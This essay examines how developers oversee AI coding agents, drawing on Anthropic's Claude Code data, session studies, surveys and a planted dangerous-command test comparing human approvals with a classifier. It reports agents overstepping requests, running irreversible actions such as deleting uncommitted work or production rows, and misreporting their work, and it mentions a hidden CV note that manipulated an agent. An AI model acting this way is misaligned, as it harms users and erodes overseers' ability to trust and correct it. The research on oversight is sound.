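A better agent can lower everyone's interruption rate while experience still raises it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newcomers interrupt 8% of turns in August and veterans 12%, and that improvements to the agent lower these rates to 5% and 9% by December. If veterans account for half the turns in August and all of them in December, the company's average falls from 10% to 9%. The veterans' rate is four percentage points above the newcomers' in both months, so the public curve and the internal decline can both be right.

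### Did trust accumulate steadily?

Anthropic's suggestion of "a steady accumulation of trust" resembles the stage model that Bonnie Muir adapted from research on trust between people and proposed for industrial machines in the 1980s. In her model, operators first find a machine predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith that it will cope with situations they haven't seen it handle. Trust grows with repeated good performance and shrinks after failures. If Claude Code users behaved this way, they would use auto-approve more over time but cut back for a while after a bad mistake.

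Muir's own experiments gave the model mixed support. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), she and Neville Moray had operators supervise a simulated plant. Trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that didn't affect the plant's overall performance. But with a few notable exceptions, trust changed very little with experience. The stages also came in reverse order, with faith first and predictability last. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability, not faith, best predicted overall trust. The order of the stages is too uncertain to predict what users of AI agents will do.

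These experiments raise another difficulty for the trust explanation. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and Lee also found that operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it. If experienced Claude Code users had come to trust the agent more, they should have watched it less, which by itself would mean fewer interruptions. Growing trust could explain the increase in auto-approve, but something else, such as the absence of prompts or longer turns, would then have to explain the increase in interruptions.

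#### Trust and self-confidence

Lee and Moray's account also includes operators' confidence in their own ability. Operators leave the work to the automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise take over by hand. Experience with an agent might raise both trust and self-confidence. A developer could then add to both automatic approvals and interruptions, because she trusts the agent enough to switch off the prompts for everyday work but still stops it as soon as it touches the payment code, which she knows better than anyone else.

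One Anthropic engineer's comparison of Claude with Google Maps fits this account. At first, the engineer used Google Maps only for unfamiliar routes, and used Claude for SQL, an unfamiliar language, but not for Python, a familiar one. Later, the engineer used both tools for nearly everything. In Lee and Moray's terms, trust in Claude now exceeded the engineer's self-confidence even on familiar tasks.

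The rule fits interruptions less well. Lee's operators divided the work between automatic and manual control, but a Claude Code user can also correct the agent and let it continue. Taking the next step themselves is the closest match to an operator switching to manual control, but users stopped the agent far more often to supply context or corrections.

#### Reliance that survives failures

Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, question whether trust explains continued use at all. They studied 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore through video diaries and long interviews at home or at work, then interviewed 12 of them again. They define agency as a person's ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. Many participants described a surge of enthusiasm early on, when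 they felt AI had made them more capable, and later failures did little to reduce their use.

A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with much more important things, including leaving a religious cult. When a medical student found that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice, he laughed it off: "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

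Beacock and colleagues present this as evidence against Muir's model. Their participants weighed what they gained against the harm errors might cause, so they could rely heavily on a system without believing it was reliable. A Claude Code user might likewise switch off permission prompts even though she expects mistakes, because she has decided that fixing them takes less time than approving every step.

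The study has important limits as evidence about agents. The participants mainly used chatbots, and people may be less forgiving of an agent whose mistakes take effect immediately. All the main participants were daily users, so the sample excluded anyone who had given up after a serious failure. This selection problem, which also affects the Claude Code curves, would make people look more tolerant of failure than they are. The evidence for the early surges also comes from what participants recalled in interviews, since the researchers did not follow them from their first day.

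In the study, participants who were confident in their own judgement tended to drop a failing attempt and start again, or to try another system. Lila, who doubted herself, repeatedly got stuck revising the same draft of an email and then blamed herself for the wasted time. Lee and Moray's rule broadly predicts this. Claude Code users may therefore interrupt more because they have become surer of themselves, even if their opinion of the agent hasn't changed.

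#### Gradual curves from sudden changes

A gradual average can conceal abrupt changes in individuals. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, define trust as reduced monitoring, which is closer to reliance. In their mathematical game between users and AI companies, one type of user checks every round until she has seen θ safe rounds in a row. After that she checks each round with probability p, and if she catches something unsafe she returns to checking every time. Over r rounds with a company that always behaves safely, the expected number of checks is

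θ + (r − θ)p

With θ = 10, p = 0.1 and r = 100, she checks each of the first 10 rounds and a tenth of the remaining 90, so she makes 19 checks instead of 100. Her behaviour changes suddenly after the tenth round. If a thousand users had thresholds spread between 5 and 750 rounds, the share who had begun checking less often would rise gradually, much as the use of auto-approve does, even though each user's trust had risen at most once.

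The accounts differ most clearly in their predictions about what users do after a failure. Bashir's cautious user goes back to checking everything, and under Muir's model she would also become more careful. Many of the people in the ethnography would carry on as before. Anthropic could check whether users who interrupted Claude Code to correct a serious mistake switched the prompts back on in their next few sessions. Without such a comparison, the auto-approve curve is good evidence that average reliance grew gradually, but weak evidence about trust.

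### The data that would separate the explanations

Anthropic already holds most of the records needed to test these explanations. Following the same people over time would show how much of the rise comes from light users quitting. The sessions just before and after a person first turns on auto-approve would be especially useful. If interruptions jumped right after the switch, that would support the idea that users had moved from approving actions beforehand to stepping in while the agent works. A slow rise over months with no change in settings would more likely mean that users were learning or taking on harder work.

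Anthropic could also publish interruptions per minute, to remove the effect of turn length. The rate should be the number of interruptions divided by the total time the agent spent working, including time in interrupted turns but not time spent waiting for the user to answer a prompt.

Anthropic could test whether the rise in interruptions comes only from a shift toward auto-approve by plotting the interruption rate against user experience separately for each approval setting. If it did, the lines would be flat, near 1% for manual approval and 21% for auto-approve. Sessions in which the user has exempted some commands from the prompts would need a third line. Claude has already sorted sessions by task difficulty, so Anthropic could also plot the rate against experience for each difficulty level.

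An analysis would have to combine these breakdowns, because a developer may switch on auto-approve in the same week she starts a harder project with longer turns. Even a combined analysis would not solve the problem that people choose when to switch. Researchers could solve this by randomly assigning new users to different starting settings, on work where mistakes are easy to undo. To compare trust with self-confidence, they would also have to ask users to rate both while they work, as Lee did with his operators.

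Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot partnership with METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford. A similar arrangement for Claude Code could give independent researchers the breakdowns by person, minute, setting and difficulty that the published averages lack.

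## Do other studies of developers find the same?

Other researchers have confirmed that developers give coding agents a lot of freedom and still correct them constantly. They have not shown that individual developers do more of both as they gain experience. Because these researchers can't see Anthropic's records, they have studied sessions that developers chose to publish, asked developers about their habits, and watched them work.

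### Most corrections come after the agent has finished

*SWE-chat* is a public collection of developers' real sessions with AI agents. Developers contribute by installing Entire.io, a tool that saves the conversations alongside the code in a public repository, which stores a project's files and their history online. The September 2026 release covers almost 18,000 sessions by 589 people in 707 repositories, more than three times as many sessions as the April release.

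Besides interruptions, the researchers counted pushback, meaning messages objecting to what the agent had just done. The user may correct the agent ("you changed the wrong file"), reject its work ("undo that") or report a failure ("it's still crashing"). In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after 45.7%. They therefore objected to about half of all turns, and roughly nine in ten of those objections came after the agent had stopped.

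Anthropic's interruption curve therefore covers only a small part of how people correct an agent. Suppose an experienced user stops the agent halfway through a bad edit, while a newcomer waits until the end to complain. The experienced user has interrupted more often, but both have made one correction. Anthropic would also have to count the complaints after each turn to find out whether users correct the agent more as they gain experience, or just earlier.

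Pushback includes messages from users who change their minds, as in "actually, let's do X instead", so it doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake. A small language model sorted the messages. On 100 test messages, its labels matched the researchers' 79 times on whether a message was pushback and 67 times on the exact kind. The 46% is therefore a rough figure, and any split between corrections, rejections and failure reports would be rougher.

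Claude Code can draw up a plan before it changes anything, and users often interrupt it after it finishes the plan but before it touches the code. The step in which it finishes planning makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, yet it was the last step before 14.7% of interruptions. Some interruptions are thus close to refusing a proposal.

Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, even though users handed over much more of the coding. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code (code saved to the project's history) grew from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Users in those sessions pushed back about as often as everyone else.

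Results differed despite the similar rates of pushback. Code from those sessions introduced 0.47 potential security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. The comparison is crude, because an automatic scanner counted the flaws and two of its rules account for 46% of them. But it is a good reason not to treat frequent objections as proof of effective oversight.

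The sample is biased because it leaves out sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent produced and so never committed any of it. Some of the worst sessions are therefore missing, possibly including ones with many interruptions. The contributors are also early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

### What the agents did against users' wishes

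Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined what developers objected to in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from the April release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies are not independent. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories.

A language model searched each session for episodes where the developer's messages showed that the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or intended. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

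| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Expanded a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Claimed that an upload had succeeded when it had not |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Broke a feature that had worked before |
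| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Treated a fault in particular files as a cache problem |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Took a question as permission to change the code |
| Ran a command or tool wrongly | 2.9% | Used an incorrect file path |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes fall into several categories. The most common complaint is about instructions the developer had already given, which suggests that clearer instructions would prevent only some of these failures.

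In 90.5% of episodes, the failure only wasted effort or reduced trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work.

Tang and colleagues counted only failures that a developer objected to, so in principle the developer noticed every one of them. They didn't count mistakes that the agent fixed before anyone complained or mistakes that nobody saw. The study therefore can't show what share of mistakes people catch.

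This also limits what we can conclude from the figures on repair. The outcome was clear from the conversation in only 9.3% of episodes. Among those, the agent fixed the problem after pushback in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The last figure understates how often agents fix their own mistakes, because developers seldom complain about mistakes that agents fix quickly. The self-corrected share was about 20% for badly formed commands, which usually produce an error message that identifies the problem.

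The two studies also show that the measured rate of correction depends heavily on how researchers define a correction. Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 developer messages in command-line sessions. Most of those sessions came from the April release of *SWE-chat*, which had reported pushback in 41% of turns. The rates differ so much largely because Tang and colleagues counted a string of complaints about one failure as a single episode and kept only well-evidenced cases.

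In code editor sessions, the rate was about 13 episodes per 100 messages. Developers tend to work more closely with an agent in an editor and hand over larger jobs on the command line. They may complain more in an editor because they see more of the agent's work, but the two groups also used different agents for different tasks. When agents caused damage, it reached something outside the project in 7.8% of command-line cases and 1.6% of editor cases.

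From February 2025 to April 2026, the rate of episodes per message fell, while broken constraints and misreported work made up a growing share of the episodes. Better models, more skilful users or the growing number of command-line sessions could explain the falling rate. Like the decline in interventions among Anthropic's staff, this is a change over calendar time, not over individual users' experience.

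### Knowing the task and knowing the agent

Anthropic's June follow-up compared sessions by how well the user knew the task, not by the user's experience with the agent. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

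Claude did more between user messages when it made more of the decisions. It took about 8 actions per turn when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Much of the gap between experts' twelve actions per prompt and novices' five appears to come from other differences between the sessions. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with a raw difference of 140%.

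Expertise made a clearer difference to results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved her goal and there was hard evidence, such as a passing test. Novice sessions met that standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

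That fits the idea that people who know a subject intervene more effectively. But Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user whose session went smoothly may have looked more expert.

Suproteem Sarkar's *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025) found that experienced developers accept agent-written code more often. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that users grant agents more freedom over time, though experienced developers may be new to agents. They may accept more code because they request code that is easier to use, or because they are quicker to judge it. According to Dhanorkar and colleagues, the study also estimated that organisations using the agent in the code editor Cursor merged 26% more changes into their projects. Neither result shows whether experienced developers interrupt the agent more.

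### Autonomy differs more between people than between tasks

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how developers combine giving agents freedom with checking what they do. Its survey covered 203 developers in August and September 2026. Respondents had used agents for a median of 12 months, half used them daily, and 79% named Claude Code among the agents they used most.

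The respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% chose 4 or 5, compared with only 34% for planning. Still, 12% supervised testing closely and 13% let the agent plan independently.

To compare the two sources of variation, Wu and colleagues fitted a model in which a rating is the sum of an overall average, a developer effect, an activity effect and a remainder:

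rating = average + developer + activity + remainder

The developer's share of the variation is then

Var(developer) / [Var(developer) + Var(activity) + Var(remainder)]

Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. Measured by standard deviation, developers differed from each other about 3.6 times as much as activities did.

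The other 70.3% is the remainder, which combines measurement error with developers' differing preferences about particular activities. If one developer lets agents write tests but not documentation and another does the reverse, the activity matters a lot to both, but their preferences cancel out in each activity's average. The result therefore shows that developers disagree about which activities deserve more freedom and that some are more permissive overall, but not that they ignore the task. Some people also tend to choose high numbers on any scale, which would inflate the developer's share.

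The dropout explanation of the Claude Code curves depends on lasting differences between people, but Wu and colleagues did not test whether permissive users are also more likely to keep using the agent. They describe an earlier survey, by Choudhuri and colleagues, of 448 Microsoft developers. In that survey, people with more AI experience or a higher tolerance for risk were willing to accept more autonomy. Because the survey compared different people, it can't separate the effects of learning from those of temperament either.

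### Why developers step in

In the survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They most often did so because the agent had:

- misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%)
- chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%)
- changed more than they had asked for (51%)
- been about to modify files it should not touch (35%)
- been about to run a risky or destructive command (34%)

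Respondents could choose several reasons, and the percentages show how many people chose each one, not how often each problem occurred. Even so, the ranking of reasons fits the published sessions, where broken constraints and misread intentions were far more common than lasting damage. Developers seem to supervise mainly to get the result they want. Preventing accidents is a less common reason, perhaps because agents seldom attempt anything dangerous, or because people don't notice when they do.

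Developers wanted the agent to stop and check with them at similar points: 65% before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% when the instructions were ambiguous. Past problems seem to shape these preferences. Among people who had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to ask about ambiguous instructions, compared with 40% of the others. Among people who had stopped an agent for using too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in about overruns, compared with 20% of the others.

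Wu and colleagues tested 70 such pairs of reasons and check-ins and found a significant association in 14. None of the 14 involved risky commands, so developers who had stopped a risky command were not detectably keener on any check-in than those who had not.

### Careful with code, less careful with approvals

A developer can inspect the code an agent wrote, but the code won't show that the agent read a password file or sent data to an outside service. Wu and colleagues therefore asked people how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The share who did so often or very often ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools, and 64% did so for at least one type.

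Developers who reviewed code carefully were not much more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. In a sample of this size, a difference this small could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.42, so careful code reviewers could be considerably more careful with approvals than the rest, or somewhat less careful.

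People who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes, were less likely to approve four of the seven types, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff may give people something concrete to check before they approve, but people who read diffs may simply be more thorough.

#### More autonomy, less scrutiny

Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. They compared autonomy in each of the 11 activities with approval habits for each of the 7 types of action, and this pattern appeared in 48 of the 77 pairs. The correlations were weak to moderate, between 0.16 and 0.43, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They found no sign that these developers compensated by reading the remaining approval requests more closely or by making more use of safeguards such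 as restricted access.

For Claude Code, this suggests that users who turn on auto-approve more often probably don't compensate by judging the remaining prompts more strictly, so any protection they have must come from watching the agent and reviewing its work. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers may shift their attention from approvals to monitoring, and hypothesize that people who watch and interrupt the agent review approval requests less closely. That would link the two Claude Code curves, but the hypothesis has not been tested.

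#### Knowing about incidents

Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents were less careful with approvals, not more. Of the 147 who knew of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review. Among the 46 who reported none, the figure was 43%. The odds were thus 103 to 44 in the first group and 20 to 26 in the second, about three times as high. (The percentage itself is only 1.6 times as high.)

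Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the odds ratio only fell to 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78) when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had joined the survey. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since approving commands unread makes an incident more likely. Either way, knowing the risks did not seem to make people cautious. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more unreviewed approvals than other developers for six of the seven types.

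#### How far to trust the answers

These findings rely on people's reports of their own behaviour over the past month. The survey didn't ask whether they had exempted some commands from approval, and approving a familiar, harmless command without checking it can be sensible. An experiment that plants dangerous commands among ordinary ones tests more directly whether people read what they approve.

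Recruitment is another problem. Wu and colleagues found participants through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. They received 583 responses and kept 203. Basic checks removed 122, including duplicates and self-declared bots, and a manual review removed seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

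By far the largest cut removed 251 responses from people in the social media group who had finished in under 13 minutes. The researchers chose that limit after seeing two clusters of completion times, so it could have discarded fast but honest answers. But it removed nobody from the Prolific group, and the main results pointed the same way in both groups. The sample is still far from representative, because 64% of respondents lived in the United States and people who had given up on agents could not take part.

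### What supervision consists of

The 57% who said they watched the agent seem to contradict the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which most of the 17 developers rarely watched. Those interviews were held a year earlier, in July and August 2025, when participants were giving agents fairly small tasks. Survey respondents may also count an occasional glance as watching.

Live monitoring was one of four kinds of oversight in the interviews. The first happened before the developer gave the agent a task. Some participants wrote standing instructions about the project or listed things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. The second was joint planning, in which the developer and the agent agreed on an approach and split the work into pieces the developer could test separately. The third was monitoring while the agent ran, and the last was review.

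The interviews also suggest why people correct agents after a turn more than during it. Two participants said that redirecting an agent mid-task was inefficient and unreliable. For one of them, P02, the agent didn't get back on track even when given the right context, and P02 had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. A developer who expects this may reasonably let the agent finish first.

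Participants also took shortcuts when they reviewed the work later. They treated a good plan as a sign of good work, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When they knew too little to judge, they tended to trust the agent, as P14 described doing with unfamiliar software libraries. P07 gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer if they agreed. These shortcuts fail in predictable ways, since an agent can depart from its plan and tests cover only what somebody thought to test.

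Park and colleagues saw a similar division of work when they observed 19 developers. They replaced Sheridan's five stages with seven:

- **Plan:** write down the goal and its limits, often with the agent's help. The plan also serves as the agent's first instructions.
- **Monitor:** follow the agent's reasoning, commands and changes as it works.
- **Wait:** leave the agent running and do something else.
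- **Review:** compare the finished work with what was wanted.
- **Teach:** send the agent a correction.
- **Manual fix:** make the correction by hand.
- **Update assets:** record lessons in files that will guide the agent next time.

After a correction, the developer returns to monitoring or waiting and then reviews again. After a manual fix, she goes straight back to review. If she finds a fundamental problem while monitoring, she stops the agent and makes a new plan.

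Developers also switch between monitoring and waiting within a single run. One participant, P3, would read for a while, do something else, come back, and stop the agent if something seemed really off.

Park and colleagues then looked for the same stages in Reddit discussions among developers. In a first sample of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 relevant passages, of which 366 concerned review and only 73 concerned monitoring. This imbalance is consistent with both the interviews and the session logs, though people may not discuss their habits in proportion to how often they practise them.

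Experience may not always bring more interruptions. In the last stage, some developers on Reddit kept a file of the agent's past mistakes, or wrote small programs that ran a test automatically after every edit. If these measures work, an experienced user should have less reason to interrupt, because the project's files already contain her usual corrections.

### Which studies measure change with experience

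Of the results here, only Anthropic's February curves group people by how many sessions they have had with an agent, and even those curves may compare different people at each point. The other main studies report results from a single point in time or trends over calendar time.

| Study | What it compares | Information about experience with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-chat* | Months, and how much code the agent wrote | Many people have several sessions, but the analysis does not put them in order |
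| Tang and colleagues | Months, and editors with command lines | No comparison by experience |
| Anthropic, June | Sessions with more and less expert users | Covers knowledge of the task only |
| Wu and colleagues | Developers and activities at one time | Length of use, as a control in one analysis |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | 17 developers' accounts of their work | Each person's own rating, given once |
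| Park and colleagues | 19 developers, each on one task of about 40 minutes | Regular users only |

The public *SWE-chat* collection could support a better test, since 78% of its 589 users contributed more than one session. A researcher could put each person's sessions in order and check whether that person interrupts more in later ones, and whether their complaints at the end of a turn fall at the same time. People may have used agents for months before they installed the logging tool, so their earliest sessions could be missing, but the test would still show whether individuals change.

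## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Session logs show only the mistakes that someone noticed. Researchers can measure how often people miss a dangerous action by planting one among ordinary actions and counting how many people refuse it. Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers, and 86% approved the dangerous command.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

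Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of auto mode as the default. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve them by reflex.

The approval rate is weak evidence either way. Let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous prompts that users refuse, and f the share of safe prompts that they refuse. Then

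approval rate = 1 − dh − (1 − d)f

Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous (an invented figure). A reviewer who refused every dangerous command and allowed every safe one would approve 99.9% of prompts, more than real users do, and one who never looked would approve 100%. At least 29 of every 30 refusals by real users would be of safe commands, perhaps because the user wanted the job done another way. If users went from refusing 13.6% of dangerous commands to refusing all of them, the approval rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

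Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, quote an earlier rate of 93% for Claude Code. If the two figures measure the same thing, refusals have more than halved. Users may have become careless, or the agent may have started asking to take more sensible actions.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for single actions, so they don't accept every request. But a plan gives them more to object to, because it specifies what the agent will build and how. A developer who wants the agent to reuse an existing library will reject a plan to write a new one, without any thought of danger. Developers probably dislike a far larger share of plans than of commands, so the two rates would differ even if people read both with equal care.

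### The planted command

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The vendor recorded each decision, and Anthropic compared it with how auto mode's classifier, the software that approves or blocks each action, handled the same command.

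The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the software stopped and how many only the person stopped, and the other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Software allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

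Adding the person's judgement to the software's would have helped very little. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the software alone. People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the software let through. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the software missed were probably less obviously dangerous, and people found those harder too.

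The classifier's 89% score is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, because a program that blocked every command would score 100% and be useless. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, or how many the testers refused. It also doesn't say how many different commands the test included. If the 1,053 prompts drew on only twenty commands, the score would mostly depend on how the classifier handled those twenty.

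#### Misses early and late in a session

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. That 5% is barely above the 3% of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work, so late in a session the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. The comparison is rough, because the two groups are different people in different settings.

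Tiredness would explain the fall, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others from the start, for example by working faster. Anthropic also doesn't give the size of this late group. If 5 of 100 testers refused, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 2.2% to 11.2%. That is below 17%, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance unless the group was very small.

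However, fatigue during the session explains few of the failures. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early, compared with 86% overall. Breaks or shorter sessions alone would therefore not have fixed the problem.

### What the testers had to lose

Anthropic's experiment may have counted some sensible judgements as failures. A command that would wipe a developer's laptop does little harm in a disposable test environment, so testers who understood this could reasonably have approved it. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Three of the 18 people interviewed also said they paid less attention in such environments.

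Other features of the study could have pushed the result in either direction. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, or more confident that the organisers would prevent any harm. They were also paid to take part and didn't have to maintain the codebase for years, which may have made them less careful than real users. But clearly dangerous prompts are presumably much rarer in ordinary work than the study's one per session, so real users may be even less prepared for them.

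Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to justify approving actions automatically. The vendor collected the data, but Anthropic doesn't say who chose the commands. Anthropic's classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so commands chosen to fit those categories would favour the classifier.

Some evidence comes from real work, where users did have something to lose. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but users chose their own approval settings, so the two groups may have been doing different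 work. Flagged sessions are also not a random sample.

The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers refuse dangerous commands on their own projects. But permission prompts could be a dependable safeguard only if the true rate were several times higher. Even if these developers refused three times as often as the testers, they would approve about 59% of dangerous commands.

### Unread, misunderstood or acceptable

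A tester who approved the dangerous command may not have read it, may have read it without understanding it, or may have understood it and not minded. Anthropic's counts don't separate these cases, which need different remedies. For example, a clearer prompt won't help somebody who never reads it, and a rest break won't help somebody who can't tell what the command does.

Many prompts are hard to understand even with full attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run. In 31 of the 290 reports the study examined, an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of existing systems, found that most approval prompts in deployed products show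 a raw command on a single line. A plan in ordinary language is much easier to judge, which may be another reason people reject plans so often.

People did better when they received plain descriptions and had nothing else to do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and spending. In one condition, 34 participants decided whether to approve each of the agent's 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants refused 59.6% of those. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

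Nothing real was at stake in that experiment either, so low stakes don't always lead people to approve nearly everything. But the two refusal rates measure different things, because Yan's participants met an unrequested action in more than a third of their prompts, and some of those actions were harmless. For example, 30 of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Even with clear descriptions, short sessions and frequent reasons to refuse, 12 of the 34 let the agent read private messages it had no need to see.

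Interrupting people helps somewhat. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with secretly manipulated agents. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed how the agent ranked job candidates. Fewer than one in ten participants noticed anything odd when they had seen only a general notice at the start, compared with about a quarter when an alert interrupted their work and they had to acknowledge it. Technical professionals did no better than other people. Most people still missed the problem after acknowledging an alert, though the study tested whether they noticed a bad result rather than how well they judged a command.

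### What an independent replication would need

The most useful replication would study developers working on their own projects, because a destructive command then threatens something they care about. Researchers could keep the safest feature of Anthropic's design and change only the text of the prompt. They should randomize when the dangerous command appears, so that developers who see it early are comparable to those who see it late. Each developer should see only one such command, since anyone who spots it will probably watch for more.

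The researchers would also need to plant harmless commands that look unusual, because otherwise a developer who refuses anything unfamiliar would seem to have excellent judgement. People with no stake in the classifier should write the dangerous commands, which should be numerous and range from obvious to subtle. Publishing the results for each command would show whether a few easy or difficult ones skewed the average. The classifier should be given the same context and the same harmless commands as the developer.

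A short interview right after the decision could show whether the developer had read the prompt, what she thought the action would do and whether she believed her files were at risk. Anthropic reports how refusals changed during a session but not over months of using an agent. Recruiting both newcomers and people with hundreds of sessions would fill that gap.

### Habituation, complacency and the irony of automation

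Security researchers had documented habituation long before coding agents existed. Salerno and colleagues review earlier studies in which people paid limited attention to Android permissions and understood them poorly, and others in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that people habituated less to warnings whose appearance kept changing. Permission prompts usually look much the same each time, apart from a line of text.

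In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee, P17, said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. These are self-reports, like the unreviewed approvals that developers admitted to Wu and colleagues. In the same survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. Anthropic's testers rarely seemed to take such precautions. The survey respondents may overestimate their own care, or they may protect their own machines better than the testers protected a test environment.

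Unlike habituation, complacency can develop without a repeated signal. It occurs when a machine works so reliably that its operator stops checking it properly. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that experts are prone to it as well as beginners. A developer who answers email while an agent works can therefore become complacent even if auto-approve has removed every prompt.

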